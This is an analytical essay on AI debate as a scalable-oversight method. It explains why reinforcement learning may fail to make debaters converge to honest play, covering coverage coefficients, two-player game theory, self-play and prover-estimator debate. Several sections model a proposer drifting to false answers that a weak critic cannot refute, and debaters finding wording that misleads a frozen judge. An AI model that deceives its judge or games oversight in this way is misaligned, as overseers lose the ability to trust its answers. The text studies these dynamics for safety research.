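A type of question that makes up 1% of deployment but 0.01% of training contributes a factor of 100. If the honest argument has probability 0.2 on those questions, that contributes another factor of 5, so the combined ratio is 500 and comes mostly from the choice of questions.

The two kinds of gap need different remedies. Adding questions of the missing type fixes the gap in questions. In the example with the rare 2%, the training set already contained the questions, and doubling their number would only raise the expected number of honest successes from 0.32 to 0.64. Easier variants, hints or a better starting model would help more. For a critic, the mix of questions also changes as the proposer learns.

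### Coverage of situations

A debate runs over several turns, so one can also measure coverage by the situations a policy reaches. Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy reaches situation s at step h and takes action a there, and let μ_h(s, a) be the corresponding probability in the training data. Concentrability is the largest ratio d_h/μ_h over all situations, actions, steps and policies in the class under study.

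*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) explains how offline learning, which works from a fixed dataset, relies on concentrability. When concentrability is low, a standard algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from a moderate amount of data. The guarantee also needs completeness, which means roughly that if the learner's class of value estimates contains an estimate for one step, it also contains the estimate this implies for the previous step. Algorithms that assume the worst where data are thin can work under a weaker condition, in which the data need to cover only the optimal policy.

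An online learner collects its own data, so Xie and colleagues introduce coverability, the lowest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve. Under completeness, they prove that an algorithm called GOLF falls short of optimal play over T episodes by a total of order

H · √(C_cov · T)

up to logarithmic factors and the size of the function class, where H is the number of steps and C_cov is the coverability. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√T, even though the learner does not know which distribution has good coverage. GOLF manages this by deliberate exploration. It keeps every value estimate consistent with the data so far and acts on the most optimistic one. Policy-gradient training of language models has no such mechanism, so the theorem does not apply to it.

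Some distribution always covers the optimal policy, since the policy's own episodes cover it with a ratio of 1. Online learning therefore requires more than the existence of a dataset that covers honest debate: the starting model must supply that dataset, or the learner must be able to find it.

Low coverability is also a strong condition for text. Each pair of a situation and an action at a given step has a highest probability with which any policy in the class can reach it. Xie and colleagues prove that coverability equals the sum of these probabilities at the step where the sum is largest. With ten possible moves at each of six steps, there are a million transcripts. If the class contains every policy, then for each transcript there is a policy that produces it with certainty, so coverability is a million. It is much lower if many transcripts amount to the same situation. With 20 underlying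 situations and five moves in each, it is at most 100.

### When a final verdict is enough

Process supervision rewards each step, while outcome supervision gives only the total at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under good coverage of situations, outcome supervision needs more data only by a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the observed totals and then hands them to an ordinary offline algorithm. For any policy π, the error in its estimated total reward is at most of order

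H^(3/2) · √(C_sa · log(|R|/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of episodes, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C_sa is the largest ratio between π and the data for any single situation and action.

The bound does not depend on the ratio for whole episodes, which can be exponentially larger. Jia and colleagues show that, in situations that are common in the data, errors in the fitted step rewards cannot cancel out in the data and then add up under a new policy on a large scale. Many different beginnings and endings pass through the same situation, so if the errors before or after it varied a lot, the errors in the episode totals would vary too, and the fit to the data would be poor.

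This argument works only if different episodes pass through the same situations. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is an action and the situation is all the text so far, the ratio for single steps essentially becomes the ratio for whole episodes. The six-choice critique loses the advantage too, because the critic wins only if all six choices are right, so the situation has to include whether the earlier choices were right. The starting model has a probability of 0.3⁶ of reaching the last choice with the first five right and then getting that one right. The single-step ratio is therefore again about 1,370, compared with 3.3 if the six choices were rewarded independently.

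Similar results hold for online learning. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that outcome rewards and step rewards are almost equivalent under bounded coverability. It also constructs a problem where a learner with step rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted shortfall, while a learner with only outcome rewards needs exponentially many. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, any algorithm with outcome rewards may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model. These results are compatible with those of Jia and colleagues, who assume that the data already cover the good policies. Rewarding only the final verdict is therefore enough when coverage is good, but does not ensure good coverage.

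### The dispute over base models

Coverage limits language-model training in practice to the extent that reinforcement learning fails to find strategies that the starting model almost never samples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

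Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found a valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training makes a model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, but that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can add them.

Much of the 2026 evidence on mathematical reasoning agrees with them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that training a 4-billion-parameter model roughly doubled its single-attempt success rate on competition problems, from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. They then had the base model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. This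 changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. In one solution, substituting "Wait" after a sum led to a check for double counting. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy, so the trained model had apparently learned when such a check was useful.

Yang compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they had started from. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points of net gain on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the base model could already solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the grade-school problems it examined that a small model had solved only after training. These problems were easy, so the result is weak evidence about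 rare strategies.

*Select and Improve* (2026) tests the same idea by controlling which strategies the starting model has. Models that had learned only forward or only backward reasoning improved under reinforcement learning, then levelled off at about 60% and 50% respectively on harder problems. A model that had learned both did much better, because training could select the right strategy for each type of problem.

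However, there is also good evidence that a trained model can solve problems its starting model fails to solve in many attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that learned to write formal specifications for programs. It solved more problems than its fine-tuned starting model at every number of attempts up to 256. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to nearly 100% on a family of puzzles where its starting model had solved none in 128 attempts. They also cite ProRL, a long training run that did well on puzzles where the base model was weak. Yang, however, found that a later ProRL model's entire gain on physics, at its training length,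 came from finishing its answers within the token limit.

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure what a model can solve. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a training run with far more rollouts could still find a solution that the model missed in 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that a finite number of attempts cannot identify everything a model can generate. Overall, current training seems mostly to amplify strategies that the starting model already samples at least once in a few hundred attempts. There are exceptions, but a convergence argument for debate would have to explain why honest arguments should be among them.

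Training can also reduce coverage. Yue and colleagues found that the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell as training continued. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that coverage can fall even with exact gradients and a single decision. In its example, the base model starts with a coverage coefficient of at most 6, and coverage then worsens while the reward rises. Getting within ε of the best reward and staying there takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, with or without a penalty for drift.

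### Reaching a strategy in stages

C compares the target with the starting model, but the learner samples from a new policy after each update. The ratio π*/π₀ is the product of the ratios between successive policies, so a ratio of a million can be made up of six ratios of ten. Suppose each stage rewards a behaviour that already appears in one rollout in ten, and reinforcing it makes the next stage's behaviour equally common. The learner then needs tens of rollouts to find each stage's behaviour, instead of a million to find the final strategy directly.

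Sun and colleagues show how this can work with puzzles in which a model writes programs in an invented language to sort robots by patterns of coloured tape. Training made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. The researchers then rewarded the share of tests passed, and performance improved for about 100 steps before levelling off with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. After they switched back to rewarding only full passes, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

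Partial credit had made complete solutions just common enough to find, though it had not taught the model to solve the puzzles. With 768 rollouts per step, even a success rate of 0.01% gives the learner a complete solution about every 13 steps.

Besides the easier questions already discussed, debate could provide stages of its own. For example, a critique that doubts the right step without proving the error might win three votes out of eight instead of one. In the single-question proof of Foster and colleagues, only the hidden response earns a high reward, so no sequence of small improvements leads to it.

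The intermediate steps can also earn less than the starting strategy. Suppose vague attacks win 0.3 of the votes, specific objections with a correct number win 0.9, and specific objections with a wrong number win 0.1. A critic that gets the number right 10% of the time averages 0.18 with specific objections, so training pushes it back towards vague attacks. At 30% accuracy it averages 0.34, so training pushes it towards specific objections. Training also favours correct numbers over wrong ones, so a critic that starts at 10% may still succeed if its accuracy passes 25% before it stops making specific objections.

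## Coverage conditions when two players learn together

The coverage coefficients for a single learner assume a fixed opponent. When the proposer and critic learn together, the proposer can give honest answers thousands of times and still learn to avoid them if the critic never samples the refutations that would make false answers lose.

### A game where trying honesty is not enough

The table gives the proposer's average payoff in a small invented game. The critic gets the negative of each entry.

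| | Specific refutation | Vague attack |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| False answer | −1 | 0.6 |

A specific refutation challenges one step in a way the judge can check. It defeats a false answer, but against an honest one it does only slightly better than a vague attack. The only equilibrium is an honest answer against a specific refutation. The proposer's payoff would drop from 0.2 to −1 if it lied, and the critic would lose another 0.1 if it were vague.

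If the critic never samples a specific refutation, only the right-hand column matters, and in that column the false answer earns 0.6 while the honest one earns 0.3. Trying the honest answer more often only gives the proposer a more precise estimate of the 0.3.

If the critic uses specific refutations in a share q of debates, an honest answer earns 0.3 − 0.1q and a false one earns 0.6 − 1.6q. The honest answer earns more when 1.5q > 0.3, which means q must exceed 20%. At q = 10%, a false answer earns 0.44 and an honest one 0.29, so training moves the proposer towards false answers even though it regularly samples both honest answers and refutations.

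The critic has a strong incentive to reach 20%. It earns 0.6 for refuting a false answer and −1 for attacking it vaguely, so refuting gains it 1.6. The incentive weakens as the proposer improves. If the proposer is honest with probability p, the average gain is 1.6 − 1.5p, which falls to 0.1 when every answer is honest. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, the critic can detect a gain of 1.6 from one refutation but needs about 36 to detect a gain of 0.1.

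The −1 in the table also depends on the critic being able to find the error. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on code and logic problems helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Because both players learn at once, honesty can become rare before the critic reaches 20%. Under the natural gradient rule,

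dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1.5q − 0.3)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1.6 − 1.5p)

and the plain gradient squares the factors p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). The next table shows how low the share of honest answers falls if it starts at 50%.

| | Refutations start at 0.00073 | Refutations start at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 21% | 6% |
| Plain gradient | 0.4% | 0.0005% |

With exact gradients, honesty recovers in all four cases because the critic eventually passes 20%. With sampled debates, recovery is very unlikely in the last case. By the time the critic can reliably refute false answers, the proposer gives an honest one only about five times in a million, so the proposer now has an exploration problem because it rarely samples the answers it needs to learn from.

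### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out which data a learner needs to find an equilibrium from a fixed dataset. Let μ* and ν* be the equilibrium policies of the two players. They distinguish three conditions:

- Single-strategy coverage: the data include everything that can happen when μ* plays ν*.
- Unilateral coverage: the data also include what happens when either player keeps its equilibrium policy and the other plays anything at all.
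- Uniform coverage: the data include every combination of moves in every situation.

Data on the best policy can be enough for a single learner. In a game, the learner also needs data on what each player would get by deviating, because otherwise it cannot determine whether a pair of policies is an equilibrium. In the two-by-two game, unilateral coverage requires every cell except the false answer against the vague attack. A proposer and critic with no training in debate may well fail to produce this data. If the critic is always vague, they fill the unneeded cell and leave two of the three required cells empty.

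The unilateral coefficient C* is the largest value, over all situations and pairs of moves, of the probability under one of these required pairings divided by the probability in the data. Suppose the proposer is honest half the time and the critic gives a specific refutation with probability 0.00073. The proposer's coverage coefficient is only 2, but a false answer is followed by a specific refutation in 0.0365% of debates, so C* is about 2,740.

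Cui and Du prove with a pair of games that no weaker condition is enough in general. In debate terms, the games look like this:

| | Specific refutation | Vague attack |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| False answer | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

If the uncertain entry is 0, the equilibrium is an honest answer against a specific refutation. If it is 1, refuting a false answer backfires, perhaps because the judge misreads the refutation, and the equilibrium is a false answer against a vague attack. A dataset with unlimited examples of the other three cells fits both games equally well. For any pair of policies an algorithm returns, the players' possible gains from switching total at least 0.25 in at least one of the games. The argument also works when the players take turns, as they usually do in debate.

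In the first game of this section, honesty is the unique equilibrium only if the entry for a false answer against a specific refutation is below 0.2. A developer therefore needs evidence of how the judge responds to such a refutation, which data on honest answers cannot provide.

This is a worst-case result. A particular game may be solvable with less coverage, for example if the critic's skill at refuting easy errors transfers to harder ones and so fills the empty cell.

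Cui and Du also show that unilateral coverage is sufficient. With n recorded games, their algorithm gets the sum of the players' possible gains down to order

√(C* · S · A · B · H³ / n)

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of situations, A and B are the numbers of moves available to the players, and H is the number of steps. For games with alternating turns, the factor A · B disappears. The algorithm is pessimistic for each player, so it scores rarely observed moves low for whichever player is choosing.

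Language-model training usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which changes how fast the error shrinks but not the coverage condition. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) prove in *Beyond Pessimism* that with such a penalty the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, without deliberate pessimism. They still assume unilateral coverage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this result to games with many steps in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* and explain why the penalty can replace pessimism. As with a single learner, the penalty keeps a move rare if the reference model rarely makes it, even when the move's estimated value is high.

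Penalising departures from a reference model protects the learner from overrated moves, but it can also suppress the refutation. Suppose the reference model answers honestly half the time and refutes specifically with probability 0.00073. With a penalty of size β = 0.1, at the equilibrium of the penalised two-by-two game, the proposer is honest in only 66% of debates and the critic refutes specifically in 24%. If the proposer were more honest than that, the critic would gain so little from refutations that the penalty would push it back towards vague attacks, and the proposer would again do better by lying. With β = 0.02, the honest share rises to 98%. A convergence proof for the penalised game could therefore be correct even though, with β = 0.1, a third of the answers at equilibrium are false.

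### Mismatch coefficients and two learning speeds

A debater in training collects its own data against an opponent that is also changing. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proved the first finite-sample global convergence guarantee for two players that both run policy gradient in a zero-sum game. Each player sees the state of the game, its own moves and its own rewards, but not the other player's moves.

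Daskalakis and colleagues state their coverage condition in terms of the minimax mismatch coefficient. Let ρ be the distribution of situations in which games start, and d(π₁, π₂) the distribution of situations that arise when π₁ plays π₂. For each policy π₂, take the best response π₁ that keeps the largest value of d(π₁, π₂)/ρ as small as possible. The coefficient is the highest such value over all policies π₂, or the same quantity with the players swapped if that is higher. Requiring the coefficient to be finite is weaker than requiring concentrability for every pair of policies. They construct a game with five situations where the coefficient is finite but d(π₁, π₂)/ρ is infinite for some pairs of policies.

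In debate the coefficient is normally infinite. Every debate starts from a question, so a situation where the critic faces a particular false solution has probability zero under ρ, even though some proposer policy leads to it. A developer could make the ratio finite for chosen situations by starting some debates from flawed solutions or saved partial transcripts. The critic would then practise on false answers even if the proposer had stopped giving them.

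Broad starting points would still not make the critic try the right move. The theorem uses forced exploration to address this, with each player making a uniformly random move with a small probability ε. With two moves and ε = 0.1, the critic would give a specific refutation at least 5% of the time. Forced exploration would not work for text, because a model that picked every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a given 20-token refutation on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

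The players must also learn at very different speeds. For convergence to within δ of equilibrium, the theorem sets the slow player's learning rate proportional to δ^10.5 and the fast player's to δ^6. Ignoring constants, the fast player learns about 30,000 times as quickly when δ = 0.1. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player effectively trains against the strongest reply to its current policy. The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over its policies during training.

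For debate, the natural choice is a fast critic and a slow proposer. In the two-by-two game with refutations starting at 0.00073, when the critic learns ten times as fast, honesty falls only to 46% instead of 21% under the natural gradient, and to 4% instead of 0.4% under the plain gradient. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a related assumption about training, relying on standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria. But Kenton and colleagues update one shared model with the rollouts from both roles in every batch, so the two roles cannot have separate learning rates. A developer could give the critic's rollouts more weight or train two separate models. The theorem does not cover the first option, because it assumes that each player has its own parameters.

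### What self-play supplies

Self-play gives each debater an opponent that is also learning, which widens the range of situations in the data. In *SPIRAL*'s game experiments, a language model trained against a fixed Gemini model won no games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. Its gains on reasoning tests levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent, while a model trained by self-play kept improving.

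In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect when they trained one model both to write prompts that provoke harmful answers and to respond to such prompts safely. Its attack prompts were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. A critic that learned to catch one kind of error would probably push the proposer towards other kinds in the same way, and so get practice catching those too.

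They also prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely, as judged by the reward model. As with debate, the guarantee depends on training reaching the equilibrium, which they acknowledge is hard in practice.

### Refutations that neither copy tries

Self-play can make a refutation more common only after the critic has produced it once. If the same model plays both sides, it probably tends to overlook the same errors as critic that it overlooks as proposer.

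*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes this limitation in terms of restricted games, which contain only the strategies found so far. In the two-by-two game, suppose the population has both honest and false answers but only vague attacks. Solving the restricted game gives a false answer against a vague attack, and in the full game the critic could gain 1.6 by switching attacks. The best pair in the population is an honest answer with a vague attack, where the two players' possible gains add up to only 0.4, but the payoffs in the restricted game give no reason to choose it. The usual way to extend the population is to add a best response trained against the current mixture. That works if the new learner finds the specific refutation, which is the same exploration problem the original critic faced.

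Training more copies of a policy does not necessarily improve coverage. *PopGen* (2026) reports five experiments on a cooperative task where two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. Each experiment trained four policies by self-play from different random seeds. Only one of the five sets of policies covered all four landmarks, and in another set all four policies settled on the same landmark. Adding earlier checkpoints to a population gave little extra variety, because they behaved like less skilled versions of the final policies. Debate is competitive, so the numbers may not transfer, but copies of one language model start with the same tendencies, so there is even less reason to expect them to differ.

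Exploration noise gives board-game programs some protection against loss of coverage. AlphaZero scales this noise to the number of legal moves, as *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) points out, but a debate has no comparable list of legal moves. Self-play may even make a language model lose randomness faster. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained a model to set problems for itself and solve them, and found that its outputs became less varied during training. They stayed more varied when only the solver role was updated, probably because updating both roles puts twice the pressure on the same weights.

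A win rate near one-half is weak evidence that self-play has found good strategies. Throughout training, the self-play model in *SPIRAL* won between 50% and 52% of its games against a copy from 16 steps earlier, but two copies with the same blind spot would also split their games about evenly. A better test is to freeze the policy and train a new opponent to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for an agent that plays liar's poker, a bluffing game, and found that new opponents won less against later checkpoints.

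This test gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is, because the new opponent has to explore as well. Wang and colleagues started their attackers against KataGo from random weights, partly to encourage exploration. The KataGo developers then started 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring-shaped attack was already under way. At one setting, the original attacker then won none of 50 games. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a version of the defended program that searched 4,096 positions per move. Starting games from chosen positions thus fixed the known weakness but not close variants of it, and a critic trained on a fixed collection of flawed solutions could have similar gaps.

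### Cycling and the average policy

The two-by-two game has no cycles, because a specific refutation is the critic's better move whatever the proposer does. Cycles can arise when a player's best move depends on what the opponent does. Suppose the proposer must hide an error in either the algebra or the case analysis, and the critic can check only one. The critic wins 1 if it checks the part with the error and loses 1 otherwise. At equilibrium, each player chooses between the two parts at random, picking each with probability 1/2.

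If the proposer puts 80% of its errors in the algebra, the critic learns to check the algebra. The proposer then moves its errors to the case analysis, the critic follows, and the proposer moves back. If the critic starts out checking the algebra 50% of the time and both players follow the natural gradient rule with small steps, both probabilities keep swinging between 20% and 80%. At every moment, at least one player has a predictable habit that the other could exploit. Daskalakis and colleagues note that players with equal learning rates can stay a constant distance from equilibrium in this way, and credit the result to *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017).

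Over a full cycle, however, each probability averages 50%, which is the equilibrium. The reason is that in a one-step game the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. The average of the proposer's policies therefore earns, against any fixed critic, the average of what those policies would have earned separately. Let v be the proposer's average payoff during training, and suppose that in hindsight no fixed policy would have earned the proposer more than r₁ extra, or the critic more than r₂ extra. Then

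- no proposer policy earns more than v + r₁ against the critic's average policy;
- no critic policy holds the proposer's average policy below v − r₂.

The amounts the two players could gain by deviating against each other's average strategy therefore add up to at most r₁ + r₂. For no-regret learners, r₁ and r₂ shrink to zero, so their average strategies approach equilibrium.

In a debate with several steps, the payoff is no longer linear in the probabilities of individual choices. Suppose one checkpoint always picks double counting as the likely error and then looks for a number counted twice, while another always picks a missing case and then looks for a number left out. Both could be good critics. But a policy that averaged their probabilities at each step would pick one error and then look for evidence of the other half the time. Averaging the checkpoints' weights is no safer, because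 a network's outputs are not linear in its weights. A developer could avoid both problems by storing many checkpoints and picking one at random for each whole debate, but this would mean deploying some that are individually easy to exploit.

Other methods make the latest policy converge. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* gives a general procedure that turns the averages of one learning process into the latest policies of another. Its fastest guarantee requires each player to observe the payoff gradient, which in a one-step game amounts to knowing the expected payoff of every available move, including untried ones. The penalty for drift also damps cycles. In the penalised games of Chen, Zhang and their co-authors, the latest policy converges to the penalised equilibrium, with an optimisation error of order 1/√T after T rounds of self-play. Rare refutations may still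 be rare at that equilibrium.

Keeping old opponents in the training data is a more practical remedy. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, studied self-play between a model that sets questions and one that solves them. An earlier method penalised repetition only within each batch, so questions varied within a batch but increasingly resembled those from previous rounds, and performance usually stalled or declined after three rounds. Their method stored past questions, penalised new ones for resembling any of them, and put some of the old ones back into the solver's training. Performance then kept improving over five rounds. A debate developer could similarly store old false answers and reuse them in training so that the critic does not forget how to refute them. This would preserve coverage the critic once had, but would not supply refutations it had never found.

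### Assumptions that fail for language models

Many of the convergence proofs treat a policy as a table with a separate entry for each move in each situation. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves that the latest policy converges fast in penalised games, but lists its reliance on such a table as a limitation. A language model has no separate entries, and if one model plays both roles, updating it as critic also changes how it writes solutions as proposer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a more realistic parametrisation. It proves that the latest policy converges with high probability under self-play policy gradient. The analysis also points to a possible instability, which the method corrects with an extra stabilising step.

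The numbers of situations and moves are a more basic obstacle. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees a near-equilibrium at close to the best possible rate once the number of samples exceeds the order of S · A · B · H¹⁰, where S is the number of situations, A and B are the numbers of moves available to the two players, and H is the number of steps. A toy debate with 20 situations, two moves per player and six steps would need about 5 billion samples to reach that threshold, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a real debate, almost every transcript is a new situation. Theorems that use estimated payoffs instead of a table of situations and moves avoid this count, but they assume that the class of possible estimates contains the true payoffs. For debate, the class must include the judge's actual response to refutations that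 the data may not contain.

Debate training can meet a common assumption, that payoffs stay the same, by keeping the judge frozen, as Kenton and colleagues do. But debaters can still mislead a frozen judge. *GameSmith* (2026) notes that in training on games, by contrast, the player who sets the task cannot manipulate the outcome. If the proposer in a debate finds wording that lets a false answer survive a specific refutation, the payoff entry of −1 rises. Once it exceeds 0.2, honesty is no longer the equilibrium of the game the debaters are actually playing.

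## What the theorems about debate protocols leave to training

Theorems about debate protocols concern which strategies exist. They typically show that for a true claim some honest strategy beats every opponent, and that for every liar there is an opponent who can win. The honest strategy can be any policy in a large class, including one that a given model would follow once in a trillion rollouts. The theorems include neither the starting model nor a coverage coefficient. Theorists have since found honest strategies that require much less computation than those in the 2018 proof, and a few have also looked at how players might learn them.

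### Affordable honesty

The 2018 proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this assumption for the honest side. If solving a problem takes T steps, their honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. In one version, debater A writes out the whole computation, debater B names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

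In return, the debaters have to write out an argument that people could in principle check from start to finish. When a problem requires finding a solution, such as a plan with a justification, the theorem takes the solution as given and counts only the computation needed to defend it. Training in the paper simply consists of pretrained models learning to win the game by self-play. But B still has to learn where to look for errors. If a transcript of 1,000 steps contains one error, a B that names one step at random per debate finds it on average once in 1,000 debates. The theorem guarantees that B has enough compute to check every step, but not that B will start doing so during training.

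### Learning with a best-response oracle

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses the learning itself. In its model, two players meet over repeated rounds, each choosing among N possible responses. For responses n bits long, N is 2ⁿ. The paper uses a no-regret method called follow the perturbed leader. Each round, the player adds up what every possible response would have earned against the opponent's past play, adds a random number to each total, and plays the response with the highest sum. After T rounds, the player's total regret is of order √(T ln N).

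The logarithm keeps the number of rounds manageable. For responses of 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693, so reducing the average regret to 0.05 takes about 280,000 rounds, ignoring constants. However, finding the highest sum means comparing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ responses, or about 10³⁰¹. Chen and colleagues leave this search to an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that returns the best response after the random numbers have been added, and they count each call as one unit of time.

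The oracle does all of the exploration. In the earlier example of a proposer that gives false answers and a critic that has only made vague attacks, the oracle would return a specific refutation as soon as the record of false answers outweighed the random numbers, because it accounts for the payoffs of untried responses. A trained language model can return only what it samples. If a specific refutation has probability 0.00073 per sample, choosing the best of 64 samples would find one only 4.6% of the time. The critic could then have low regret relative to the responses it samples but high regret relative to the refutation.

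The random numbers are also essential. Even with an oracle that returns the exact best response to past play, no efficient algorithm can in general keep regret below order √N. A perfect search for good replies therefore does not guarantee convergence, which supports treating exploration and convergence as separate premises.

The accompanying experiment tested only the value of randomness. Two copies of GPT-3.5 debated 100 reading-comprehension questions before a judge that could not see the passage. Sampling the debaters' words more randomly and adding noise to the scores they saw raised the share of correct verdicts (p = 0.045). The researchers did not train the debaters, and they assigned one side the correct answer, so the result does not show how closely a language model can approximate the oracle.

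### Obfuscated arguments

In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into q subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the process repeats for d rounds until the judge can check the remaining subclaim. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this in their paper on prover-estimator debate with a number x, the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that x is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the range of possible factors into, say, six intervals, and asserts that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these assertions is false, but finding out which would mean factoring x. The honest debater can only choose an interval at random, and its opponent then splits that interval again. If only one of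 the 6⁴ = 1,296 intervals after four rounds contains a factor, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,296 chance of catching the lie.

When an argument is obfuscated, the winning reply is rare and also beyond the debater's computing power, so better exploration would not help much. Buhl and colleagues therefore list exploration guarantees and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

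### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate is a response to this problem. The prover defends an answer, and instead of a critic that must find the flaw, an estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability p that the correct answer is yes. A random draw turns p into a yes or no, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
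2. The prover states whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, taking into account the draws for the previous ones. Another draw provisionally makes that subclaim true or false.
4. A rule agreed in advance determines whether the main claim holds, given these draws. Let m be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The prover earns m − p times the weight of the round if it had called p too low, and p − m times that weight if it had called p too high.
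5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the main claim. After d rounds, a human judgement takes the place of m.

The estimator receives the negative of the prover's total reward. The weights grow by a factor ρ each round and end at 1. For ρ = 2 and d = 4, the initial reward has weight 1/32 and the later ones 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. An estimator that lies at the start has to contradict itself later or face the human judgement at the end, and by then the rewards have enough weight to outweigh what the honest prover lost earlier.

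The estimator can respond to the obfuscated argument about x by stating that x is certainly not prime and giving the first interval a 1/6 chance of containing the factor. If the draw puts no factor there, the estimator gives the second interval a 1/5 chance, and so on until the last interval is certain. Every set of draws then contains exactly one false subclaim, as it should. Overall, the estimator gives each subclaim a 1/6 chance of being false in the first round, 1/36 in the second and 1/1,296 in the last. A prover that claims that this last probability is too high gains 1/1,296 in almost every debate, but loses nearly 1 in the rare debate where it picked the interval with the factor. The prover gains nothing on average, and the estimator does not have to find the factor.

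Exploration is probably easier for the estimator than for a critic. A critic has to write a specific refutation, which it may sample very rarely, while an estimator has to adjust a few numbers, and even small adjustments change its expected reward. Most of the difficult search then falls to the prover.

### Stability and its correction

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose a true claim rests on six steps, all of which must hold. The estimator calls the claim false and spreads the probability of error evenly over the steps, so the honest prover can expose only a small error in any one of them. This is harder if the claim rests on six pieces of evidence and holds whenever at least four of them do. To deny the claim, the estimator must then make at least three pieces false in every draw, so the probabilities it assigns to the pieces being false must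 average at least 1/2. The table shows both cases for ρ = 2 and d = 4, assuming the same rule at every level.

| Rule for the main claim | Doubt per subclaim in round 1 | Doubt after four rounds | Honest prover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six subclaims must hold | 1/6 | 1/1,296 | 0.0008 |
| At least four of six must hold | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.0625 |

If the estimator were honest, the prover would earn 1/32, or about 0.031, in both cases. Lying therefore raises the estimator's reward under the first rule and lowers it under the second.

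Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this difference with a condition called ρ-stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim by at most ρε. When all the subclaims are true, ρ is 6 under the first rule and 2 under the second. They also require that a single policy available to the prover answer the question and all the subclaims correctly, a condition called provability.

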